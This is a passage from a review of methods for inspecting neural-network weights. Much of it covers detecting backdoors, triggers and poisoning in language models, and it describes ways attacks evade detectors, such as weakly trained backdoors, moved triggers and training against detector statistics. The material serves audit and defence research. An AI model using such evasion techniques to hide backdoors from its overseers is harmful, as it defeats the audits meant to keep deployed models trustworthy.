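This trains the adapter to make each version give its own correct answer. If the training works, an inspector can add the adapter to a new fine-tuned version, ask the same question and get the correct answer for that version.

In their main experiment, each version had a hidden topic, such as basketball. If a message began with a "SEP code" that started with three particular digits, the version steered its answer towards the topic. Otherwise it behaved normally. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on another 100. A language model graded the guesses at each topic from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true one. The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B and 4.82 on Gemma3-4B, whereas the same models without it scored 1.21 and 1.12. It scored nearly as high (4.58 to 4.66) when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included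 no triggers of that kind.

But the adapter could not recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the three digits, and it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models they tried. Random guessing would get about one in 1,000 right. They compare the task to reversing a hash function, which was also the obstacle in the Jane Street puzzle. They don't claim to have shown that finding triggers is harder in general. Combining the adapter with a search might do better.

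The adapters also worked only on the kind of version they were trained on. Another adapter, trained on 8,760 versions that had each learned about one invented news event, could summarize the event as a headline, with scores of 4.22 and 4.56. When Goel and colleagues gave news versions to the topic adapter and topic versions to the news adapter, the scores dropped to between 1.08 and 1.25, about the same as asking the model directly. They think more varied training examples might fix this.

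The base model supplies those examples, since anyone who has it can fine-tune it thousands of times with known results. This isn't possible with a finished model of unknown origin. The method also involves running the model, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter learns to interpret the weight changes or the activations they cause.

### Recovering training data

The weight difference also contains clues to the training data. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights to reduce the loss on some examples, so texts that would push the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned ones are likely to resemble those examples. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use gradients to pick the best-matching texts from a large public collection. They test the selection by training a model on it and comparing the result with the original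 fine-tuned model.

| Fine-tuning task | Random public texts | Selected texts | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic (accuracy) | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| Learning from web documents (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between for each token. On the news task, the selected texts closed 15 percentage points of the 23-point gap between random data and the original model. The method can do this even if the collection contains none of the true training data, so it recovers a usable substitute for that data, not necessarily the data itself. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what kind of material went into a model, but not for someone trying to prove that a developer used a particular copyrighted article.

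### Taking the weights apart

Other methods try to explain how a model works instead of what changed. They first break it into parts that are easier to interpret than single units. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use transcoders for this, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. Instead of reconstructing a layer's activations, a transcoder imitates what the layer does, turning the layer's input into its output by way of a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a vector e that determines which inputs activate it and a vector d that it adds to the output. The direct effect of feature i on a feature j in a later layer is

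(activation of i) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation depends on the text, but dᵢ · eⱼ is a fixed number that one can calculate from the weights. The method, called WeightLens, uses these fixed numbers to describe features:

1. Multiply the feature's vector e by the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with unusually large results.
2. Find earlier features with an unusually strong connection to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
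3. Run the model on each candidate token, and keep those that really activate the feature.

Most of the connections are noise, so WeightLens counts only extreme outliers. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, a token has to be 4.5 standard deviations above the average in step 1. Even then, if the results followed a bell curve, about one of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would pass by chance. Step 3 removes such chance matches, but it requires running the model.

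WeightLens found a description for 59% of the features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. On a sample of Gemma's features, its descriptions were about as good as those from methods that use thousands of texts. But it can describe only features that respond to particular words, not those that depend on context. In Gemma and Llama, context-dependent features are especially common in the middle layers, where WeightLens found the fewest descriptions, with the low point at Gemma's layer 12. GPT-2 showed no such drop, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the newer models encode word order. The share of features described partly recovers in later layers, where some features link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

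WeightLens needs no text to describe a feature, but it depends on a transcoder, which takes a lot of text to train. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder only approximates the model.

Parameter decomposition avoids the approximation by splitting up the weights themselves. It aims to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter on any given input. The two-unit network for |x| splits into two such components. One contains the weights of the unit for positive numbers, with zeros everywhere else, and the other contains the weights of the unit for negative numbers, again with zeros elsewhere. They add up exactly to the original weights. On the input 3, deleting the second component doesn't change the output.

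Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method for finding such components in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* in 2025. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, introduced a version that splits each matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ and trains a small helper network to predict which pieces matter for a given input. To check the predictions, it shrinks the pieces predicted not to matter by random amounts and penalizes any change in the output. Both papers used toy models whose correct decomposition was more or less known, so they don't show whether the method would scale to a large language model. The method also requires running the network on data to find out which components matter, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone.

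### Statistical backdoor detectors

An inspector who only wants to know whether a network contains a backdoor (also called a trojan) can use weight statistics, even without a base model. TrojAI, a US government research programme, ran a series of competitions on detecting backdoors. The organizers gave each team a set of networks labelled as clean or backdoored, and the teams then had to classify new ones. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that Huster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple linear classifier trained on weight statistics can detect trojans in several kinds of network and compete with other methods, without running the networks.

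This approach depends on labelled examples of backdoors, and attackers can invent new kinds. Kabra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pitzalis and colleagues on adapters for language models, in which good results on familiar attacks did not carry over to unseen ones. Kabra's group ran into the same problem in their own experiments with hand-made statistics.

Those experiments used tiny transformers that read four tokens and choose one of ten classes. In the standard attack, a trigger token in the first position makes the network choose the attacker's class. The network gives its answer at the last position, so its attention layer has to carry the signal there, which enlarges the two matrices that carry it. A hand-made score that combines the size of these matrices with how strongly a single direction dominates them therefore detects this attack well, with an AUROC of 0.93. If the trigger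 is in the last position, the signal doesn't need attention, and the score's AUROC drops to 0.52. If the attacker trains the backdoor 50 times more weakly, which makes it work only 40–90% of the time, the AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues wanted a detector that doesn't depend on knowing the attack. Their weight oracle is a language model, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, trained to take another network's weights as input. The target networks have about 2,000 weights each, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, which the oracle doesn't receive. A small trained layer converts each row of a weight matrix into a vector as long as the language model's word vectors and adds a label for the matrix the row came from.

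They first tested whether the language model could use this input at all, by training it to carry out the target network's computation. It learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, although its accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, for about 2,000 training steps before jumping to 92%. But when they asked for a whole block of the network at once, accuracy stopped at 45%. The block computes

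h + W₂·GELU(W₁·h)

where h is the block's input and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The output includes h itself, and a classifier that sees only h and none of the weights gets 45.1% right. The language model had found this shortcut and never learned to use the matrices. If Kabra and colleagues hadn't checked what one can achieve without the weights, 45% on a task with ten classes could have passed for a partial success at reading them.

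Breaking up the computation solved the problem. The language model runs five times for each run of the target network and does one matrix multiplication each time, while ordinary code does everything in between. This way, it gave the right output for 99% of the test cases on networks it had not seen before. This result shows that a language model can take in weights accurately. It doesn't show that the model understands the network, since any computer can multiply matrices exactly and the ordinary code handled the order of the steps.

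For the detector, Kabra and colleagues trained the model to answer 17 fixed questions about a network's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons or a dominant pathway through its attention layer. The training set consisted of about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate but harmless oddities, such as added noise or enlarged matrices. None had a backdoor, although some had something close to one, a token that pushed the network towards a particular class wherever it appeared. To judge a new network, they combine the model's answers to 13 of the questions into a single suspicion score.

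The oracle's average AUROC over five runs was 0.93 on the standard attack and 0.81 on an even mix of four kinds of attack. The fourth kind is a standard attack whose training also penalizes unusual values of the statistics that the hand-made detectors use.

| Kind of backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Hand-made attention score | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
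| Same, trained to avoid detection | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weakly trained | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The hand-made score is slightly better than the oracle on the attack it suits, but its worst result is worse than any of the oracle's. An inspector who doesn't know which attack to expect would therefore prefer the oracle. But the figures for single attacks are probably imprecise. The main test used 50 networks with backdoors, and if the mixed test was the same size, each kind of attack had only about a dozen. With so few networks, chance could easily explain a difference of a few hundredths, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.45.

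When Kabra and colleagues started the oracle's training from parts of the successful simulator, it became a worse detector overall, with its AUROC on the mixed test falling from 0.81 to 0.73. Its AUROC rose to 0.97 on the standard attack but fell to 0.50 on weakly trained backdoors. They conclude that the simulator had learned to follow the attention pathway, which helps only when the backdoor uses that pathway.

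It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. A linear classifier on its early-layer activations reaches 0.88 on the standard attack, compared with 0.93 for the complete oracle. Kabra and colleagues say those early layers do much the same as the hand-made statistics. They did not test whether a much smaller detector, trained on the same harmless oddities, would do as well.

The oracle's error rate is too high for practical use. At the setting where it catches 94% of standard backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 1,000 had a backdoor, an inspector who checked 1,000 networks would get about 200 false alarms and probably one real detection, with no indication of which was real. The oracle doesn't identify the trigger, and it was tested only on single-token triggers. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in all the weights this way would take too much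 computation for networks with more than a few million weights.

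## What can a general language model learn by reading raw weights?

General-purpose language models can learn quite a lot about a small network from its weights, especially which inputs matter and how the parts connect. They are worse at working out what the network does, and often answer with a familiar example that roughly fits. They can sometimes tell which of two larger models somebody has tampered with, but in the experiments below they named a backdoor's trigger only when they could write code. Unlike the purpose-built tools, they need no special training or collection of similar networks with known answers.

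### The MIT experiments

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a language model reads, changes or writes a network's weights by reasoning about them, without gradient descent. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small networks as text and asked which game each had learned to play. Each network had 17,253 weights and played a simplified arcade game on a 10-by-10 board. Without tools or a list of candidates, Astra named all four games: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It also worked out whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, but mistook the filled shapes for outlines.

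Astra had more trouble with a language model, Google's Gemma 3 270M. Given only the weights of two fine-tuned copies, it failed in all four attempts to identify the one trained to be sycophantic, or to agree with users even when they are wrong. Astra then got access to the models' attention patterns on prompts that it wrote itself. These patterns show how much each word draws on the words before it, and with them Astra identified the sycophantic copy in all three pairs. Getting attention patterns requires running the model, so the second test no longer relied on the weights alone. Both tests were also very small. Random guessing would produce four failures in a row one time in 16, and three successes in a row one time in eight.

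In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) credits the group with releasing complete logs but notes that some of its results are based on three or four correct answers to toy problems. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) adds that the post mixes two abilities that should be treated separately, reading raw weights without tools and analyzing them with code. He tested reading without tools on a much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and found that it could also interpret the game networks.

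Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated that test 33 times per game. Qwen named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, or 38%. To measure how much of this was guessing, they shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps the network's shape and range of values but destroys what it computes. Qwen still gave the expected answer for shuffled networks in 17 of 116 runs, or 15%. So it gets some information from the weights, but its answers are usually wrong.

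Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. Each named the correct game in all 12 runs, three for each of the four networks, and both performed at chance when the weights were shuffled. Another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Without the shuffled networks as a control, some of its correct answers would have looked like successful readings of the weights.

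### What the first layer gives away

The game networks have an unusually readable first layer. Each cell of the board has five inputs, and the prompt explains what each of the five stands for, such as the player, moving objects, or targets that earn points. There are 500 inputs and 32 units in the first hidden layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights start from a known cell and a known kind of object. To see how strongly the network responds to input i, one can combine the 32 weights that leave it:

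strength of input i = √(wᵢ₁² + wᵢ₂² + … + wᵢ₃₂²)

Colouring each cell by this number gives a heatmap of the board for each kind of object.

The heatmaps roughly show where things appeared during training. The gradient for each of these weights is the input's value multiplied by another number, so it is zero whenever the input is zero. In Breakout, the player's paddle never leaves the bottom row, so the player inputs for the other 90 cells are always zero and their weights keep their small starting values. The player shows up as a row in Breakout, a column in Pong and the corridors of a maze in Pac-Man.

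*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) produces these heatmaps with three lines of Python. Goedecke thinks a person who saw them without labels could immediately name at least three of the four games, and that a smart human researcher could have done everything in the MIT post. He considers Astra's work without tools superhuman mental arithmetic but not superhuman research. He did not test his estimate of what people could do, and one commenter disagreed that the heatmaps are so obvious, but he is probably right about the method. An auditor needs to know what the method leaves out, but may not mind whether a person could do the same.

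Goworek and colleagues investigated this by training networks on three new games, the classic Whac-A-Mole and two variants of their own, so that Astra couldn't have seen the weights before. They used the same board, prompt and kinds of input as the MIT group, and asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra worked out | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous | The player whacks a mole by choosing the action "do nothing" |
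| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship | The player moves down and sideways past hazards to a moving target, and "up" has no effect | The spaceship fires the hazards |
| A shooter stays on the middle row | Targets appear above and below; in one run, "up" and "down" fire at them | A missed shot wraps around the board and can hit the player |

Astra did read the layout. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for less time, had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it was poor at identifying the rules. It named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs on the network trained for longer, though it mistook the earlier network's game for a treasure hunt. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, and in two runs it compared the shooter to an existing game, Asterix.

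One reason may be that the rules are mostly not in the weights. A game-playing network turns a position into a choice of action, but the game determines what that action does, so the weights contain only indirect clues to its effect. In its one good run on the shooter, Astra reasoned that the player never leaves the middle row, yet "up" and "down" have strong and specialised weights, so they must do something other than move the player. It gave this answer a confidence of 64%.

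### Translating a network back into code

Sometimes a language model can recover everything a network does. In another part of the MIT study, Astra had written the weights of a Breakout network directly, without training the network. Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Opus and to a fresh copy of Astra, along with the game's rules and source code, and asked each to translate the network into a Python program. Both could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network or any of its layers.

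Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. In all 49,189 game positions the researchers tested, both programs chose the same move as the network. Both models gave the same explanation of how the network works. In the first layer, two units track the ball's direction and another four calculate where it will come down, allowing for bounces. The second layer moves the paddle there. Nothing connects to the bricks, so they don't affect the network's moves. When the researchers repeated the task without telling the models anything about the game, both still reproduced the network's outputs for every position and worked out that the inputs form a 10 by 10 grid.

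This network was constructed and is particularly tidy. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so its units are always fully on or fully off. In a network trained on the same game, nearly every weight is nonzero and the typical size is 0.08. We can therefore infer little about trained networks from the exact translation, but it does show that a language model can follow a network's logic from start to finish when the logic is clean. Astra also passed every WEBench instance with constructed weights. It passed 1,218 instances across all of WEBench, and Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani count 570 of those in which it never ran the network.

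### Reading or remembering?

A correct answer may come partly from what the language model already knows. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu repeated the MIT experiments with Opus on his own networks, and wrote down the grading rules beforehand. His game networks played Atari games, taking the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input instead of a board, so no heatmap of a board was possible. All four networks had the same shape.

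Opus named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway right every time, Breakout in four of five attempts, and Ms. Pac-Man never. Its explanations suggest that it recognised Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, because every action involving "up" had a large positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with the largest outgoing weights and matched them to published lists of what each byte stores, which it had apparently memorised. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but remembered no list that fitted them. Kundu describes finding the important bytes as reading and naming them as recall. Opus's confidence averaged 0.71 when it was right and 0.23 when it was wrong, so it seemed to know when its evidence was weak.

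The shape of a network can also mislead a reader. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four would have the same shape. He accidentally chose the shape of one of the tasks, LunarLander, and Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because of the shape. He tried again with a different shape, which turned out to match another public environment, and Opus named that environment in 21 of 28 attempts. It mentioned unused inputs only in the other seven, and its answer was right in all of them. In one of the seven, Opus used the same fact that makes the heatmaps work, which is that an unused input gets no gradient. It reasoned that the weights of such an input should still fit the pattern of their random starting values, and this let it count the six inputs in use.

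Opus was good at recognising structure but poor at answering questions about training data. Kundu gave it the middle layers of small language models and a Python session for analyzing them. Opus was asked to find the copying head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeats what came next. Its answers included the right head in all 15 runs. It multiplied weight matrices to see which heads pass information to each other, a known method that the prompt didn't mention. But when asked which language the model had learned from, it said "English" in all 15 runs, even though ten of them used models trained on Python code or romanised Japanese. In the MIT group's test, which used different models, Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts.

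Ahmed tested more directly whether a reader works out what an image classifier's outputs mean or remembers it. He trained a network of about 127,000 weights on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have a standard order, with vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the others. Opus, without tools, recognised the dataset. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes only the order of the network's outputs.

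Opus still found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, which it could have learned only from the weights. But it named every output according to the standard order, so it labeled the car and truck outputs as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. In a different run, on an unaltered network, Opus had described the limits of its method quite well: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." Ahmed ran the altered version only once, but the test is still useful because a reader who had traced the visual features of vehicles through the network would not have needed the standard order.

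Elsewhere in the study, Opus worked out roughly how long a network had been trained. Ahmed had stopped this network after three training steps. It stored a running estimate of how much each unit's output varies, which starts at 1 by default. Each step keeps 90% of the old estimate and adds 10% of the newly measured value, so if the measured values are small, the estimate after three steps is about 0.9³ = 0.729. Opus found numbers near this and concluded that training had lasted about three steps.

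Opus misidentified the subject of a fully trained network. The network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Opus said with 70% confidence that it recognised animals. Opus noticed that a feature it described as dark green favoured output 4, and concluded that output 4 meant "frog", when it stood for trees. Ahmed concludes that Opus combines accurate local calculations with memories of famous datasets, and he found no sign that it traces a signal through the middle layers. He grants that following so many weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader.

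*Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026) found that language models learned even less from the weights of networks for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Each network had 2,730 weights and had learned one of three tasks: telling open eyes from closed ones, left-fist movements from right-fist ones, or movements of both fists from movements of both feet. Three language models, including Opus, had to pick the task from six candidates without using tools. The best score was 0.33, from a run of tests that also supplied the electrode names. A reader who ruled out the three false candidates and guessed among the rest would score about the same. The same model scored 0.29 on control networks that had learned no real task. Opus usually recognised the public dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then picked the task that dataset is best known for.

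### How much does the size of the network matter?

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang found that Astra without tools read clinical prediction networks less reliably as the networks got larger. It read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457, according to Oksanen's summary in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026).

Such a drop is plausible when a reader has to carry out a network's computation by hand. Suppose the reader uses each weight once and handles it correctly 99.9% of the time, and any mistake makes the final result wrong. The reader would then be right about 70% of the time with 353 weights and about 3% with 3,457. Real readers can check their work, and small mistakes often don't matter, so these numbers are only an illustration.

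Size can't fully explain these results, because Astra identified games from networks of 17,253 weights while all three readers failed on EEG networks of 2,730. Recognising a layout takes only a rough impression of many weights, so misreading some of them does little harm. The labels on the inputs also matter. Oksanen gave Astra and Claude Fable a trained network of 253 weights that steers a tractor, and told them what its inputs and outputs mean and how the tractor responds. Both described the network correctly, and the steering rules they stated matched his measurements. A reader who knows what a small network's inputs and outputs mean only has to work out how the network gets from one to the other.

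### Auditing language models from plain text

Goworek and colleagues also tried the kind of audit that would be most useful in practice. They trained small language models with 190 million weights each, some on poisoned data that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. They then gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files and asked it to identify the poisoned one. Astra could open the files but not run code.

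In a harder version, the models were adapters for a language model with 0.8 billion weights, and Astra also received the base model. Two harmless adapters made the model talk as if to a child or act gloomy, and two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. Another test paired a harmless adapter with one whose backdoor made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help when a keyword appeared.

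| What Astra had to identify | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | 73% |

The 1% for malicious adapters is too optimistic, because the 32 cases reused the same four adapters and so weren't independent. Astra found no triggers in these tests and never described the bad behaviour correctly.

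The model poisoned throughout training was easy to spot because of changes that had little to do with its backdoor. The researchers had made the gibberish by drawing tokens from the whole vocabulary, including some special tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text. A language model has a row of weights for every token, and a row changes noticeably only if its token appears in the training text. The rows for these special tokens therefore still looked random in the clean model but had changed in the poisoned one. Astra noticed this in every run and took the special tokens to be the trigger.

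So Astra detected a side effect of the gibberish. An attacker could probably avoid leaving this trace by making the gibberish from ordinary words. Even the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B got this case right in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. The two models being compared also came from separate training runs, so they differed much more than two versions of the same model would.

The model poisoned afterwards was made by training the clean model a little more, which spread small changes over all the weights. Astra identified the two models as related but could rarely determine which came later. It mostly cited the output weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly inferred that someone had trained the model to stop early.

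A reader without code also sees very little of such a model. Kundu found that weights printed as text take 2.6 to 4.6 tokens each, depending on the format. At that rate, reading one of these models in full would take roughly 500 to 900 million tokens. Qwen's limit was about 10 million tokens, enough for at most 2% of the model, so it had to choose which parts to read.

Code seems to help with such audits. Kundu repeated the sycophancy test on three pairs of Gemma models that he had fine-tuned himself. He let Opus analyze the weights with Python but not run the models, and he supplied the vocabulary and the embedding, which link the weights to words. Opus picked the sycophantic model in all six runs, two per pair, which would happen by guessing once in 64 tries. Astra got zero out of four, but the two studies used different readers and differently trained models, so it's unclear which difference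 mattered. Still, Kundu's result means that the failure in the MIT study doesn't show that sycophancy can't be detected from the weights.

### What agents with code can find

Two benchmarks published later in November let language models use code from the start. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, present OpenWSP, whose tasks use public language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. They reorder the units and attention heads so that the agent (the language model doing the inspecting) can't recognise a model by comparing it with a published copy. In the reading tasks, the agent has to work out how someone made or changed a model.

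The scoring removes what an agent could get by guessing. Each agent also answers every question without seeing the weights. If q is the quality of the real answer, from 0 to 1, and b is the average quality of these blind answers, the score is

100 × (q − b) / (1 − b)

or 0 if that would be negative. If blind answers earn 0.5 and an agent gives the correct one of two models a probability of 0.97, it scores 94.

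Some tasks involve two nearly identical models, only one of which has a backdoor or is sycophantic. In another task, the agent has to name the phrase that triggers a backdoor, and its score depends on how many words it gets right.

| Agent | Picks the twin with a backdoor | Names the trigger | Picks the sycophantic twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97 | 85 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
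| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 38 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44 | 0 | 31 |

A score of 85 for naming triggers is a large improvement on the text-only audits, where Astra never found one. Naming the trigger still looks harder than picking the twin for all five agents in the table, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because they measure different things. Each agent tried each task once, with four scored runs for each kind of twin and ten for the trigger, so small differences between agents mean little.

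It isn't clear how much of this success came from the weights, because Moreira and Lumburovska don't report separate reading-task results for each kind of access. Some of OpenWSP's reading tasks provide only the weights, some add attention patterns, and others let the agent run the model a limited number of times. Running the model could help a lot with triggers, because an agent that suspects a phrase can enter it and see what happens.

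Moreira and Lumburovska report scores with and without the ability to run the model for 14 tasks in which the agent had to change a model's behaviour by editing its weights. Being able to run the model raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average score from 55 to 78 and Claude Sonnet's from 25 to 75, and all the other closed models also improved. This is only indirect evidence about reading weights, since an agent can also find a good edit by trying many. On a set of tasks that involved teaching a model new skills, the strongest agents did much worse when they had to design the edit by reasoning about the weights, with GPT-6.1 Sol falling from 73 to 37 and Opus from 49 to 15. Moreira and Lumburovska conclude that these agents succeed mainly by testing candidate edits.

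Agents had mixed results on questions about a model's history. Three perfectly identified which layers were copied from another model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 63 at identifying which two of five text collections a model was fine-tuned on, and in what proportion, but only 32 at telling whether the fine-tuning went through the data one, three or ten times.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) provides a cleaner test of weights-only reading. Ten of its 42 tasks forbid running the network. An agent with code could rebuild the network and run that instead, so the software checks for calculations that look like a forward pass. The tasks include identifying what a small network was trained to do, finding copying heads, and comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to name the concept it was taught.

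On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 on these ten tasks, Claude Opus 0.74, and the weakest of the five agents 0.47. The scale doesn't correct for guessing, so the lower scores are hard to interpret. Runs that the software flagged for breaking the rules count as zero until someone reviews them, and nobody had yet, so the true averages may be higher. Marasini and colleagues don't give results for single tasks, and none of the tasks they describe involves naming a trigger.

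In another group of five tasks, the agents had to work out why a language model failed at something. Either it had never learned the ability, or it had the ability but something else got in the way, such as a tendency to repeat itself endlessly. A small edit can bring out a hidden ability, but the agents had to leave the model alone if the ability was missing. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

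## How much does extra effort buy?

Extra effort helps a lot when the inspector has a method that suits the network, but can achieve almost nothing otherwise. The best measurements come from tiny networks and ordinary software, where researchers have counted the operations or dollars used to reach each answer. For large language models, researchers have reported a few figures for hours of work, but nobody has measured how much more an inspector learns by working longer.

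### Long proofs and short ones

If an inspection produces a proof, the proof's length is one measure of effort. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights, and the average accuracy is 99.92%. The researchers wanted to prove that a given network is right on at least some fraction b of all inputs.

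Their proofs have two parts: a program that calculates b from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so they measure a proof's length by counting the program's arithmetic operations. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

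To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the network computes its output. The network's single attention head gives each number a score, which rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. On the input (5, 12, 60, 58), 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as 58. The head copies what it attends to, so the network outputs 60.

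In such a network, a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on inputs like (5, 5, 60, 58) and (12, 12, 60, 58), it must also be right on (5, 12, 60, 58). The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. It also calculates each number's contribution in advance, so it doesn't have to run the whole network for each combination.

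Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as if they were the most harmful one, and replace some matrices with simpler approximations. A proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't check, which lowers b.

| Proof | Operations | Values left unexplained | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
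| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ | 95.31% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The third column is a rough measure of how much we don't know about the network. It shows how many numbers we would still need to determine the network's behaviour after granting the proof's assumptions about its structure.

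Starting from the best pairs proof, 16 times as much computation raises the proved accuracy by 25 percentage points. Getting the last 4.6 points takes a further 4 million times as much. A modest amount of understanding therefore saves nearly all of the computation needed for the highest proved accuracy while lowering that accuracy only a little. Saving more computation lowers it much further.

The last two rows differ only in the quality of the argument. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y is between 0 and 10. The true answer is 0, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because it uses y = 0 for f and y = 10 for g. The averaging trick moves the part of g that depends on y into f before minimizing, which gives the correct answer. The researchers can tell where this will help because they know which parts of the network hardly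 vary. Here the trick doubled the proved accuracy for about the same amount of computation.

The accuracy of the understanding also matters. Some of the proofs assume that a single pattern, more attention to larger numbers, describes the whole matrix of attention scores. For proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

A bound on average accuracy does little to rule out backdoors. A backdoor triggered by one of the 16.8 million inputs would change the accuracy by about 0.000006 percentage points, far too little for any of the shorter proofs to exclude.

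### Why noise gets in the way

In these networks, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks like noise and hardly affects the answers. But the score matrix is a product of several matrices, each with some noise, and a proof that simplifies each one separately must allow for their errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

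For example, suppose we add up 10,000 errors, each of them +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, but if they are all the same, it is 100. To rule out that worst case, a proof has to show why the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason. We can always check by multiplying out the matrices, but the shorter proof was supposed to save that work.

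Later work has extended compact proofs in several directions. The first proofs covered only attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, dealt with a layer of ReLU units, in transformers that add modulo 59 using the "pizza" method. Earlier researchers had found out what this layer computes by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that each unit contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral from −π to π:

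∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Bounding the error of such an approximation is a standard calculus problem, and here the work grows with the number of units plus the number of possible inputs, 512 + 59. A brute-force check evaluates all 512 units on all 3,481 pairs. The criterion for success was a proved relative error below 100%, which is a weak requirement, but a wrong account of the layer would probably not have met it.

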